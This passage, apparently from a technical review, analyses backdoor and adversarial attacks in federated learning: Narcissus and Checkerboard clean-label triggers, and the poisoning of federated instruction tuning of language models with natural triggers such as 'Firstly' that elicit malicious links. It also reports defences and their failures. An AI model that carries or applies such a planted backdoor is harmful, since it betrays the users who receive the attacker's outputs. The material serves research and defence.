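*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. The attacker is a present or former client that knows the task, its own data and its own model. The victim is another client, whose model the attacker does not know. The clients train with FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that adds the penalty $\frac{\mu}{2}\|w - w_t\|^2$ to each client's loss to keep its local model $w$ close to the global model $w_t$. The local models still differ slightly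 from one another. The paper calls this setting black-box in its threat model and gray-box in its experiments.

Their theory starts from the two local models, $w_A$ for the attacker and $w_V$ for the victim. If the loss cannot change faster than some constant $\kappa$ times the change in parameters, then on any altered image the two losses differ by at most $\kappa\|w_A - w_V\|$. Both clients began the round with the same global model, so the distance between them comes only from the $m$ training steps since then. Xiong and colleagues bound it in terms of the clients' class proportions, $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$. With two corrections, their result reads

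$$\|w_A - w_V\| \;\le\; \eta\,d\,\sum_{l=0}^{m-1} b^{\,l}\,G_l, \qquad d = \sum_c \bigl|p_A(c) - p_V(c)\bigr|$$

Here $G_l$ is the largest gradient at each step and $b$ reflects how fast differences grow from one step to the next. The corrections address two errors in the published theorem, which adds two factors that its derivation multiplies and sums the differences in class proportions before taking the absolute value. That sum is always zero because both sets of proportions add up to one. Taking absolute values first, as in the experiments, repairs the argument if the gradients are bounded for every class.

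However, the bound covers only similarity in the mix of classes, not similarity of domain, because the proof assumes that images of a given class produce the same average gradient at both clients. Two hospitals with the same mix of diagnoses but very different scanners would have $d = 0$, and the formula would predict no difference between their models.

Xiong and colleagues tested two image networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with either 10 or 100 clients. They gave clients either equal class proportions or randomly skewed ones and tried four methods of making adversarial examples. The gap between the attacker's and victim's losses on these examples grew with the L1 distance between their class proportions. The correlation was moderate, with Spearman coefficients above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. Attacks also succeeded much less often when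 the two models' parameters were farther apart.

The undefended system's accuracy on the altered images fell below 1 percent for every attack, dataset and network, whether or not the client data were heterogeneous. Xiong and colleagues write that attacks tend to be slightly less effective with heterogeneous data, but their table reports every result only as "below 1 percent", so it cannot show a difference. Li and colleagues' models were more resistant, probably in large part because their attackers knew less. Those attackers had to train a surrogate from data alone, while a client that holds its own local model has a surrogate descended from the same global model as the victim's. Xiong and colleagues let either 80 percent or all of the clients take part in each round but do not report the results separately, so their work neither supports nor contradicts the earlier finding on averaging.

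They also propose a two-part defence. The first part is a module that processes each image before the network receives it. The module uses singular value decomposition to split the image into components of different strength, and learns to weaken the components that small malicious changes tend to exploit. The second part is adversarial training, in which each client generates adversarial examples from its own images and learns to classify them correctly alongside the originals.

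Most of the protection comes from adversarial training, which other researchers had already applied to federated learning. On CIFAR-10 with equal class proportions, it raised VGG11's accuracy under one attack from below 1 percent to 84.2 percent. The additional module raised this to 85.4 percent but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.5 to 92.6 percent. Across all comparisons, the module added 1 to 9 percentage points of accuracy under attack.

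Uneven client data weakened this defence considerably. With skewed class proportions, the same network's accuracy under the same attack fell by 32 points to 53.6 percent with both parts in place, while clean accuracy fell by 9 points. On SVHN, accuracy under attack fell from 61.6 to 36.3 percent. Li and colleagues found that uneven client data make it harder for an outside surrogate to imitate an undefended federated model. Xiong and colleagues' figures suggest that uneven data also make it harder for clients to train a robust model together, so a consortium cannot rely on differences between its members' data for protection.

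## Knowing the general task and one class: the Narcissus experiments

The attackers in the transfer experiments had some of the clients' real data or a model descended from the global model. Most outside data suppliers have neither. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked whether such a supplier can still plant a backdoor knowing only the general task and having examples of one class.

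The Narcissus paper gives face recognition as an example. A company builds a training set from photographs that many users send in. A dishonest user can alter their own photographs before sending them, but cannot see anybody else's and may not know whose faces the classifier will learn. If the attack works, the classifier mistakes anyone whose photograph carries the trigger for the dishonest user.

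This attacker's knowledge profile includes the general task, because organizations often publish what a dataset is for when they ask for contributions. The attacker knows only one class, the target, and has representative examples of it. The attacker also has public out-of-distribution data, a term from the Narcissus paper. For face recognition, this would be photographs of strangers from the internet, with different lighting and backgrounds. The attacker knows nothing about the model, the training method or the defences.

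### The clean-label condition

Zeng and colleagues assume that someone may inspect the training data before using them. Each poisoned example must therefore meet the *clean-label condition*, which means that the altered input still matches its label to a human inspector. The attacker poisons only images that really belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. The attacker's change to an image, $\delta$, can alter each pixel by at most a small bound $\varepsilon$, written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. In most of the experiments, the bound was 16 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

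This condition makes the attack much harder. With 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch reached an attack success rate of 88.12 percent when the attacker put it on images from other classes and changed their labels, but 2.60 percent when the attacker put it only on correctly labelled target-class images. The gradient formula for trigger learning predicts such a drop, since a model that already recognizes a bird learns little from a patch added to the image. Arbitrary triggers exceeded a 90 percent success rate once about 70 percent of the target-class images carried them. By then, accuracy on clean target-class images had fallen from 94 to about 85 percent, which a class-by-class check would reveal.

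Earlier clean-label attacks tried to get around the problem by making target-class images harder to recognize, or by altering them so that they affect training much as triggered images from other classes would. These methods work best with data from all the classes, which a single contributor rarely has.

In federated learning, clients label their own data, so the clean-label condition mainly restricts outside data suppliers. An attacker who controls a client may still prefer correct labels if they make the client's update look less unusual to the server.

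### A trigger that points into the target class

Zeng and colleagues blame the weakness of earlier clean-label attacks on their arbitrary triggers. A grey square has nothing to do with birds, so the model needs many examples to connect the two. They instead look for a pattern that makes pictures of birds look even more like birds to a classifier. If the attacker had the victim's trained model, it could search for the one pattern that most increases the model's confidence on all its target-class examples $D_\tau$. The victim's model does not exist yet, so the attacker uses a surrogate model $f_{\text{sur}}$:

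$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \sum_{(x,\tau)\in D_\tau} \mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,\tau\bigr)$$

The attacker first trains the surrogate on the public data, where the surrogate learns general visual features such as edges, textures and shapes. The attacker then trains it briefly on the target-class examples so that it learns to recognize that class. Next, the attacker computes $\delta^*$, adds it to a few target-class images and supplies those images for training with their correct labels. At test time, the attacker adds a stronger version of the same pattern to any image it wants the victim to misclassify.

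Zeng and colleagues give a geometric reason why this should work with the wrong public data. An ordinary adversarial example crosses a decision boundary, whose position depends on the classes on both sides. Their trigger starts inside the target class and points further inward. They argue that this direction depends mainly on where the target-class examples cluster and much less on the boundaries, so an attacker can still find it using a surrogate that has learned the wrong neighbouring classes.

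The argument is plausible, but the objective does not guarantee it. Let $z_c(x)$ be the surrogate's score for class $c$ and $p_c$ the probability it assigns to that class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the direction that lowers the loss fastest is

$$-\nabla_x \mathcal{L} \;=\; \sum_{c\neq\tau} p_c\,\nabla_x\bigl(z_\tau - z_c\bigr)$$

Each term raises the target's score relative to another class that the surrogate was trained on, so the other classes still affect the trigger. Suppose an attacker targets the label "normal" in the hospitals' chest X-ray classifier but trains the surrogate on public X-rays of hands and knees. The surrogate can distinguish a normal chest from these by its ribs, which patients with pneumonia also have. A trigger that emphasizes ribs would make an image look more like a chest X-ray without making it look healthier. Public chest X-rays with other diagnoses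 would be more useful, although these are also public out-of-distribution data.

### Three pairs of datasets

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on three image datasets and took the public data from a different dataset each time. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes, PubFig contains photographs of 83 public figures, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and Caltech-256 contains photographs of objects and animals. The surrogate and the victim were ResNet-18s, and the victim trained from scratch. Each figure below is the average of three runs.

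| Victim's dataset | Public data | Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy without and with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | Bird | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% | 95.59%, 95.20% |
| PubFig | CelebA | Miley Cyrus | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% | 93.64%, 93.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 | Bullfrog | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% | 64.82%, 64.65% |

No other clean-label attack in the comparison exceeded a 6 percent success rate on any of the three datasets, although several used data from every class. On PubFig, Narcissus needed only three poisoned photographs. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because face photographs are uniform, which makes a distinctive pattern easier to find, and because the images are larger, which leaves more room for one.

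The altered images were a small fraction of the whole dataset but a larger share of the target class. Tiny-ImageNet has 500 training images per class, so altering 0.05 percent of the data meant altering a tenth of the bullfrog images. A supplier who contributes a tenth of a class is much more important than one would expect from the 0.05 percent figure. In CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images of birds, the attacker altered 0.5 percent of the class.

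The attacker also tripled the trigger's strength at test time, assuming that people examine submitted inputs less closely than training data. At triple strength, a pattern optimized to look like a bird might fool some unpoisoned models. The results include an attack success rate of 0.44 percent for a clean CIFAR-10 model, but the trigger used is not given, so it is unclear how much of the 97.36 percent came from poisoning and how much from test-time transfer.

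A separate test used an optimized square patch instead of a pattern over the whole image. The researchers poisoned 50 bullfrog images with the patch, then displayed it on a phone next to real objects in front of a camera. The patch changed the model's prediction to bullfrog, while a white square and random noise did not. The paper gives video and screenshots as evidence but no success rate.

*Wicked Oddities* (2024) reran the unmodified Narcissus attack and got a lower success rate than originally reported, 56.16 percent. Poisoning hard target-class images instead of random ones raised the rate to 89.65 percent, while poisoning easy ones lowered it to 13.06 percent. This agrees with the gradient formula, because a model has more to learn from an image it does not yet classify confidently. An attacker's success can therefore depend heavily on which examples of the target class it happens to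 have.

### What the public data contribute

One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the public data. Zeng and colleagues omitted the second stage of surrogate training, so the surrogate was trained only on Tiny-ImageNet and never on CIFAR-10. The attack still succeeded in 85.88 percent of attempts, compared with 97.36 percent for the full method. When they used less computation for the trigger, the rate fell to 70.63 percent.

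The attacker in this experiment still optimized the trigger on real CIFAR-10 birds and poisoned them. The 11.5-percentage-point difference therefore measures the benefit of training the surrogate on the target class, not the benefit of having target-class images at all. More training on the target class did not always help, and the longest second stage reduced the attack's success rate to 83.80 percent. The gradient formula suggests the same explanation as the paper. Once the surrogate assigns every example a probability close to 1 of belonging to the target class, all the other $p_c$ are close to zero and the attacker has little left to optimize.

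The public datasets may also have been closer to the private ones than the description suggests. Zeng and colleagues state that the datasets in each pair share no classes, but some classes with different labels are similar. CIFAR-10 has a "frog" class, and Tiny-ImageNet has a "bullfrog" class. Tiny-ImageNet also includes geese and albatrosses, and the target class in CIFAR-10 was "bird". Caltech-256 has a class of frogs, and the target in Tiny-ImageNet was the bullfrog. Unless the researchers removed these classes, two of the three surrogates were trained on images very like those of the target class, under another label. An attacker on a specialized task might not find public data this similar.

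None of the experiments varied only the similarity of the public data. The three pairs also differ in image size, number of classes, target and share of poisoned images, so comparing their success rates cannot show how much the choice of public data mattered. The target-class examples came from the victim's own dataset in every case. For the X-ray classifier, this would correspond to an attacker who has normal X-rays from the same hospitals rather than from the internet.

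Zeng and colleagues built triggers with three image network architectures and tested each trigger on victim models of all three, using CIFAR-10 and 25 poisoned images.

| Victim | ResNet-18 surrogate | GoogLeNet surrogate | EfficientNet-B0 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.36% | 99.50% | 82.05% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.55% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.97% | 100.00% | 87.82% |

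The attacker's architecture did not have to match the victim's, and matching did not give the best results. GoogLeNet, the most accurate classifier of the three, also produced the most effective triggers. By contrast, Alecci and colleagues found that a mismatch in architecture almost defeated many test-time attacks. The victims in their experiments had not trained on the attacker's pattern, whereas a Narcissus victim does and can learn to respond to a trigger that was only roughly right at first. However, all three networks in the Narcissus experiment were convolutional, and it covered only one dataset.

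### Defences against Narcissus

Zeng and colleagues tried five published defences on CIFAR-10. For each class, Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that would push all images into that class, and it flags the class if the pattern is unusually small. It flagged none, probably because the Narcissus trigger covers the whole image. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then retrains the network, left the attack success rate above 90 percent. I-BAU, which repeatedly reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, worked better but erratically, and some of the backdoor remained after 100 rounds.

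Anti-Backdoor Learning sets aside training examples that the model learns suspiciously fast. It set aside 500 examples, but none of the 25 poisoned ones, and the attack's success rate stayed at 98.47 percent. The fifth defence examines images for fine-grained artefacts and detected every poisoned image. Restricting the attack to smoother patterns lowered detection to 59 percent, but the attack then needed 400 poisoned images instead of 25 to succeed 90 percent of the time.

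Zeng and colleagues suggest that the backdoor is hard to remove because the trigger resembles real features of the target class, so removing it also damages ordinary recognition. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) partly supports this. It evaluates a defence that attaches a small trainable module to the finished model. On three of four architectures, both of the defence's tests picked the wrong target class for Narcissus. Given the correct class, the defence could remove the backdoor. Competing methods also removed most of it, but they reduced clean accuracy by 18 to 76 percentage points.

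A federated server could apply some of these defences, such as fine-pruning, if it had a few clean images of its own. Only the client that collected the poisoned images could inspect them for artefacts.

### A trigger without surrogate data

Narcissus needs public data to train its surrogate. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a trigger that needs neither public data nor a surrogate. The attacker has to know only that the task is to classify natural images, and derives the pattern mathematically before seeing any training images.

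They start from the observation that poisoned images differ from one another but all contain the same trigger. For the model to learn the trigger, it should stand out from the normal variation between images. A shift of 0.04 in a quantity is hard to detect if the quantity's standard deviation across images is 0.2, but easy to detect if it is 0.02. The *Fisher discriminant ratio* measures this by dividing the squared distance between the averages of two groups by the sum of their variances. It is $0.04^2/(2\times 0.2^2) = 0.02$ in the first case and $0.04^2/(2\times 0.02^2) = 2$ in the second.

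For whole images, let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix, which describes how pixel values vary together across natural images, and let $\alpha\delta$ be a pattern $\delta$ of strength $\alpha$ added to each of them. The ratio along the most revealing direction is

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

This is large for patterns that rarely occur in natural images. The attacker does not know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption about photographs: neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. They also give all three colour channels the same pattern, with a value $g_i$ between −1 and 1 at each pixel. The quantity to maximize becomes

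$$\lambda \sum_{(i,j)\in E} (g_i - g_j)^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where $E$ contains all pairs of horizontal and vertical neighbours, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. No pair can contribute more than $\lambda(1-(-1))^2 = 4\lambda$ to the first sum, and no pixel more than $\beta$ to the second. A checkerboard reaches both limits everywhere, because each pixel has the opposite sign from all four neighbours. In a block of two by two pixels, for example, all four neighbouring pairs differ in a checkerboard and the first sum is $16\lambda$. Stripes make only two of the pairs differ, for a sum of $8\lambda$, and a uniform pattern gives zero. The checkerboard and its negative are the only maxima, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

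The attacker still needs real target-class images to carry the trigger, because the attack is clean-label. The proof shows only that the checkerboard stands out under this simplified description of images. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network learns to associate the checkerboard with the target class.

Yang and colleagues compared their attack with Narcissus, using the same limit on pixel changes and the same number of poisoned images for both. In the comparison below, the trigger is as strong at test time as in training. CelebA-8 is a version of CelebA with eight classes based on facial attributes, and IN-100 consists of 100 ImageNet classes.

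| Dataset | Poisoned images | Share of target class | Checkerboard | Narcissus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.4% | 95.72% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 10% | 96.39% | 11.42% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.04% | 100.00% | 8.29% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 40% | 83.76% | 10.25% |

The victim had the same architecture as the surrogate, which should have helped Narcissus. Yet even when both triggers were made 50 percent stronger at test time, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 99.76 percent for Checkerboard and 0.97 percent for Narcissus. Checkerboard achieved a 74.41 percent success rate with a single poisoned image. On IN-100, however, the attacker had to alter 40 percent of the target class, far more than one outside supplier is likely to provide.

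These figures do not contradict the 97.36 percent in the original Narcissus experiments, which used a looser pixel bound and a test-time trigger about five times as strong. That rate is harder to reconcile with the 50.1 percent that Yang and colleagues measured using the published Narcissus settings and 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 20 times as many as in the original. Together with the rerun in *Wicked Oddities*, this suggests that Narcissus is sensitive to experimental details and that its original success rates may not hold elsewhere.

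Unpoisoned models assigned at most 5.20 percent of images with the checkerboard to the target class, so the attack depends almost entirely on the model learning the trigger. This challenges Zeng and colleagues' explanation for the failure of earlier attacks, since a checkerboard is no more related to birds than a grey square is. A trigger apparently does not have to resemble the target class if it is distinctive enough for the model to learn from a few examples.

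The theory does not fully explain which patterns a network learns, though. Yang and colleagues tested eight patterns on CIFAR-10 at the same strength and with the same number of poisoned images. Vertical stripes reached 84.01 percent and horizontal stripes 58.44 percent, although the formula gives them equal scores. A checkerboard with squares two pixels wide reached 33.93 percent, and random noise 0.64 percent.

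Two further patterns in this test replaced the assumption about neighbouring pixels with the measured covariance of all 50,000 training images. The pattern that could vary freely across colour channels reached only 10.23 percent, so using brightness alone was essential. The brightness-only pattern reached 93.48 percent, slightly less than the pattern derived without data, so even complete access to the training images did not produce a better trigger for this task.

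The checkerboard also has weaknesses. It was less effective on transformers, a different family of networks, when they were trained from scratch. With 20 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 50.23 percent of the time on one transformer and 35.77 percent on another. None of the 19 existing defences that Yang and colleagues tested reliably stopped the attack, but strong blurring cut its success on CIFAR-10 to below 1 percent and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. JPEG compression had a similar effect at most of the quality levels they tried. A coarser pattern with more poisoned images restored much of the attack's success, but an outside supplier cannot control whether a client resizes or compresses the images it collects.

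Yang and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues trained all their victim models centrally. In federated learning, the same poisoned images would affect only the clients that collect them, and updates from other honest clients would dilute their effect. The checkerboard pattern is also derived from the assumption that neighbouring pixels are similar, as they are in natural photographs. This is true of X-rays too, so a checkerboard might work there, but the derivation does not apply to text or tables of patient records.

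### The same objective in a federated system

*Multi-Target Federated Backdoor Attack Based on Feature Aggregation* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) applies a very similar trigger objective to federated learning. For each class, the attack searches for a pattern that makes images of that class look more typical of it. The attacker knows far more than the Narcissus attacker, because it controls several genuine clients, with real data from every class, and receives the global model.

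These compromised clients train honestly until the global model has nearly converged. Each of them then uses that model and its own images to compute a trigger $\delta_{l,p}$ for every class $l$, where $p$ denotes the client. The clients share their triggers and average them in the same way that FedAvg averages models:

$$\delta_l = \sum_p \frac{m_p}{m}\,\delta_{l,p}$$

Here $m_p$ is the number of images at client $p$ and $m$ is the total across the compromised clients. These clients add the combined triggers to their own images, keep the correct labels and continue training. The attacker then has a separate trigger for each class, so it can choose the target class at test time.

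The main experiment divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 clients, 30 of them compromised, and the server selected ten clients per round. Averaged over the ten target classes, the attack success rate was 88.83 percent and clean accuracy was 89.87 percent. When Hao and colleagues gave the clients different class proportions, the average success rate rose to 93.69 percent and clean accuracy fell to 86.70 percent. They suggest that uneven data make training less stable and the model easier to attack, but they tested only one uneven division.

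They then tested the triggers on a separate ResNet-18 trained without any poisoned images, and the triggers still succeeded in 77.39 percent of cases. This is test-time transfer. Each trigger is a fixed adversarial pattern that works on many images because it imitates features that the second model also uses to recognize the class. Their term for this result, "zero-shot backdoor attack", is misleading because the second model never trained on the triggers and so contains no backdoor.

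Poisoning raised the success rate by an average of 11.44 percentage points over the clean model. It added only 4 points to the 86.66 percent rate of the trigger that targets frogs, but 20 points to the 63.72 percent rate of the one that targets automobiles. The Narcissus triggers also imitate the target class, so those experiments would need the same comparison to separate the effect of poisoning from that of the trigger itself. The checkerboard contains no features of the target class, which may be why it barely affected clean models.

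"Zero-shot" here means that the attacker did not plant a backdoor. The attacker still used a nearly finished federated model and the compromised clients' real images to make the triggers. Hao and colleagues name this need for both the clients' data and the global model as the method's main limitation. Their result therefore supports the claim that class features transfer between models trained on the same data, but they did not test whether an outsider with public images could compute equally good triggers.

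Transfer also complicates their results on defences. FLAME, a defence that discards outlying updates, limits the size of the others and adds noise, reduced the success of an older attack with separate trigger patches from 93.8 to 3.2 percent, but the class-based triggers still succeeded 90.91 percent of the time. Hao and colleagues conclude that correct labels and faint triggers make the poisoned updates resemble honest ones. That may be true, but their table cannot establish it, because the triggers would probably have worked about three-quarters of the time on a clean model, even if FLAME had removed every poisoned update. To show that the poisoned updates passed the filter, the researchers would need to count how many it rejected.

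A defence against this kind of trigger has to examine inputs at test time as well as updates during training. Hao and colleagues tried three methods that clean suspicious inputs. The one that best preserved accuracy on ordinary images kept it at 86.04 percent but reduced attack success only to 72.85 percent. Another reduced attack success to 38.78 percent, but the classifier then labelled fewer than a third of ordinary images correctly.

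Clean-label backdoors can also spread when no server coordinates the training. *CACTUS* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) studied decentralized federated learning, in which participants repeatedly average their models with those of their neighbours. The attack's triggers are meaningful features of the input instead of added noise, and the attack also shifts the model's internal features towards the target class. With 30 percent of the participants malicious, it succeeded in 51.2 percent of cases on a spoken-command dataset, averaged over nine rules for combining models. The success rate rose with the share of malicious participants and depended on which participants exchanged models.

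## Poisoned data that honest clients collect themselves

The Narcissus attacker supplied images for a model that one organisation trained centrally. In federated learning, an outside attacker who supplies data also needs honest clients to collect the poisoned examples, and the backdoor has to survive the averaging of client updates.

The most direct evidence comes from *federated instruction tuning*, in which several organisations jointly train a language model to answer questions or follow instructions. Each client holds its own question-answer pairs. The clients start from a finished language model and usually leave its parameters alone. They train a small addition to it instead, most often by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Where the original model multiplies its input by a large matrix $W$, the adapted model uses

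$$W + BA$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller matrices. Only $A$ and $B$ change during training, so clients send only these to the server, which averages them as in FedAvg.

Question-answer pairs are expensive to write, so organisations often collect them from users' conversations, paid crowd workers or public datasets. Suppose the four hospitals want a chatbot that answers patients' questions, and each adds pairs from medical forums to its own records. Anyone who posts on those forums can then supply training data.

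### What the supplier has to know

An outsider who wants to poison the chatbot needs some knowledge of the task and almost none of the system.

| Entry in the knowledge profile | What the attacker needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The domain and language of the questions | The organisations' exact plans for the model |
| Classes | Nothing, because answers are free text; the attacker chooses a target output instead of a target class | A list of labels |
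| Data | The usual format of a pair, and sources from which clients are likely to collect | The clients' other data |
| Model | Nothing | The architecture, the parameters and any access to predictions |
| Training method | Nothing | The number of clients and the training schedule |
| Defences | Enough to expect that some pairs will pass the clients' filters | The server's rule for combining updates |

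Poisoning question-answer pairs is easier for the supplier than poisoning image classification data, because the supplier writes the answers as well as the questions. A radiologist might relabel a downloaded X-ray, but a client that collects question-answer pairs normally trains on the answers unchanged. The clean-label condition applies only if somebody reads the pairs and removes bad answers.

It is hard for an attacker to learn which sources clients are likely to collect from, because it cannot check which clients collected its poisoned pairs or how many they kept. Experiments usually place a chosen share of poisoned data at each client and measure the effect, so their success rates don't account for the chance that clients never collect the data or discard it.

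### Two kinds of trigger

In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assume that the server and all clients honestly follow the training procedure. The attacker only publishes data or contributes to crowd-sourced collections. The paper calls a client that has collected some of this data an affected client.

They compare two poisoning methods. In the first, the attacker inserts short, meaningless strings of letters into questions, the way BadNets adds a patch to images. The second uses a *natural trigger*, a feature that already occurs in ordinary text, such as the word "Firstly". Both methods pair questions that contain the trigger with the attacker's chosen output.

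To show how a natural trigger could enter a training set, the researchers got ChatGPT to play a game in which it added a malicious link to its answer whenever a question contained a word like "Firstly". If a company collected this exchange for training, its model might learn to connect the word with the link. But the conversation also contains the instruction to play the game, so a model trained on all of it might learn only to follow that instruction. The example does not show that such data has affected a deployed model.

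An attacker who uses a natural trigger doesn't need to act at test time, because ordinary users type the word themselves. The backdoor is also easier to discover, because some routine test questions may well begin with "Firstly", but they almost never contain a meaningless string.

### How much poisoned data it takes

The experiments used two language models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQuestions. The ten clients had data from the same distribution. The attack success rate here is the share of triggered questions for which the model gives the attacker's target output.

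| Clients with poisoned data | Poisoned share at each | Poisoned share of all data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 92.8–99.5% |
| 10 of 10 | 6% | 6% | About 95% |
| 10 of 10 | 2% | 2% | Over 70% |
| 4 of 10 | 10% | 4% | Over 60% |
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 1% | Under 1% |

The natural trigger worked about as well as the meaningless strings, and clean accuracy fell only slightly as the poisoned share grew. The lowest rows are the most relevant to a single outsider. They show that a supplier who reached one client in ten achieved almost nothing, even with a tenth of each of those clients' data poisoned.

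In tests by Zhao, Hu and Liu, two existing defences kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the clients were affected. These were Krum, which selects an update that lies close to the others, and FreqFed, which looks for groups of similar updates after a frequency analysis. They lowered clean accuracy by one or two percentage points on average. FoundationFL, which adds artificial updates before combining everything, did not stop the attack. All three failed once most clients were affected. At that point most updates carry the backdoor, so a rule that rejects unusual updates tends to reject the clean ones. These results are more favourable to existing defences than the paper's abstract, which calls them "fundamentally ineffective".

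Outsiders who only want to lower accuracy do much worse. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) found that untargeted data poisoning had no effect in federations of up to a hundred organisations, even with plain averaging. In larger federations of devices, with 0.1 percent of clients compromised, it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.6 to 85.1 percent. A likely reason for the difference is that honest data contain many examples that contradict wrong answers on ordinary inputs, but few, if any, that contradict what the model learns from poisoned data about a rare trigger.

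### Measuring the backdoor signal

Why should small amounts of poison at different clients add up? Zhao, Hu and Liu treat the backdoor as a weak signal that affected clients transmit together. They write the update of an affected client as

$$\Delta_k \approx (1-\lambda)\,\Delta_k^{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\Delta_k^{\text{bd}} + \epsilon_k$$

where $\Delta_k^{\text{task}}$ is what the client learns from clean data, $\Delta_k^{\text{bd}}$ is what it learns from poison, $\lambda$ is the effective contribution of the poison and $\epsilon_k$ is noise. The noise differs between clients and partly cancels in the average. The backdoor parts point in similar directions and do not cancel.

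To measure the signal, they compare the average update of the affected clients with that of the clean clients. The difference, scaled to length one, is their estimate of the backdoor direction:

$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\|\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

They then split the global update $\Delta$ into the part along this direction, $P\Delta = (\hat v^\top\Delta)\,\hat v$, and the remainder. The *backdoor signal-to-noise ratio* (BSNR) compares the squared lengths of the two parts:

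$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\|P\Delta\|_2^2}{\|\Delta - P\Delta\|_2^2}$$

If the global update has length 3 along the backdoor direction and length 6 in the remaining directions, the ratio is $9/36 = 0.25$.

During training, the ratio rose quickly, peaked and then declined slowly. The researchers had predicted this because the model at first doesn't give the answers the attacker wants to triggered questions, so the poisoned examples have a high loss and produce large gradients. Once the model has learned the trigger, the loss on those examples is small, and affected clients send updates much like those of other clients. A server that starts checking updates late in training may therefore detect little sign of a backdoor already in the model.

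The peak was highest when about half the clients were affected, and it came earlier as more were affected. Above one half, the peak declines because the few remaining clean clients no longer provide a reliable average for comparison, which makes the estimated direction worse. The decline does not mean that the backdoor becomes weaker.

BSNR explains part of the mechanism, but it has limited use as a measure of danger. Computing it requires knowing which clients are affected, and a server that knew this could simply exclude them. When every client is affected, there is no clean average and the ratio is undefined, although this is the arrangement behind the highest success rates. The estimated direction is not purely a backdoor direction either. If the noise averages out and all clients learn the same things from clean data, the first equation gives

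$$\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \approx \lambda\bigl(\Delta^{\text{bd}} - \Delta^{\text{task}}\bigr)$$

so part of the measured signal comes from affected clients learning less of the main task.

### The same amount of poison, spread or concentrated

If 100 clients have 1,000 examples each, 500 poisoned examples make up 0.5 percent of the total. Those 500 could be spread evenly across ten clients, making up 5 percent of each one's data, or they could all belong to a single client and make up half of its data.

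Suppose all clients take part and each makes one gradient step on all its data. Let $\bar g_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{bd}}$ be the average gradients on clean and poisoned examples, and assume that these do not depend on the client. The global model then changes by

$$-\eta\,\bigl(0.995\,\bar g_{\text{clean}} + 0.005\,\bar g_{\text{bd}}\bigr)$$

in both arrangements, because averaging equal clients after one step amounts to one step on the pooled data. The distribution of the poison makes no difference.

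The two arrangements also have the same theoretical minimum for the damage a well-chosen attack can do, up to a constant factor. In *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018) consider an attacker who controls $k$ of $m$ data providers but can change each one's data only by a limited amount $p$. They prove that some attack can always increase the error by an amount proportional to $p\,k/m$ if the learner already makes some errors. This product is $0.05 \times 10/100 = 0.005$ for the ten clients and $0.5 \times 1/100 = 0.005$ for the single one. The actual damage may still differ, because the theorem only guarantees a minimum. The theorem also covers ordinary errors rather than triggers, and it assumes the attacker can sample from the providers' real data distributions.

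Real clients make many local steps before the server averages their models, and the equality then breaks down. Let $s(q)$ be the distance that a client moves in the backdoor direction during local training when a share $q$ of its data is poisoned. After averaging, the global model moves by

$$\frac{10}{100}\,s(0.05) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1}{100}\,s(0.5)$$

Spreading the poison is more effective if $s(0.5)$ is less than ten times $s(0.05)$. This is plausible when clients learn the trigger quickly, because further poisoned examples then add little. If a client moves by 0.4 with 5 percent poison and by 1 with 50 percent, the global model moves by 0.04 when the poison is spread and by 0.01 when it is concentrated. If 5 percent is too little for a client to learn the trigger, concentrating the poison is more effective. With $s(0.05) = 0.02$ and $s(0.5) = 1$, the global model moves by 0.002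 when the poison is spread and 0.01 when concentrated. These numbers are invented, but they show that the total amount of poison does not determine the result.

Random selection of clients makes a further difference. Suppose the server picks ten of the 100 clients for each round.

| | Ten clients with 5% poison | One client with 50% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a round includes an affected client | 67% | 10% |
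| Average poisoned share of the data in such a round | 0.75% | 5% |
| Poisoned share averaged over all rounds | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The concentrated poison has a stronger effect in the rounds where it appears, but on average nine out of ten rounds contain none, and the backdoor may fade during those rounds. The single client's update is also more likely to stand out, so a server that discards unusual updates might remove the whole attack.

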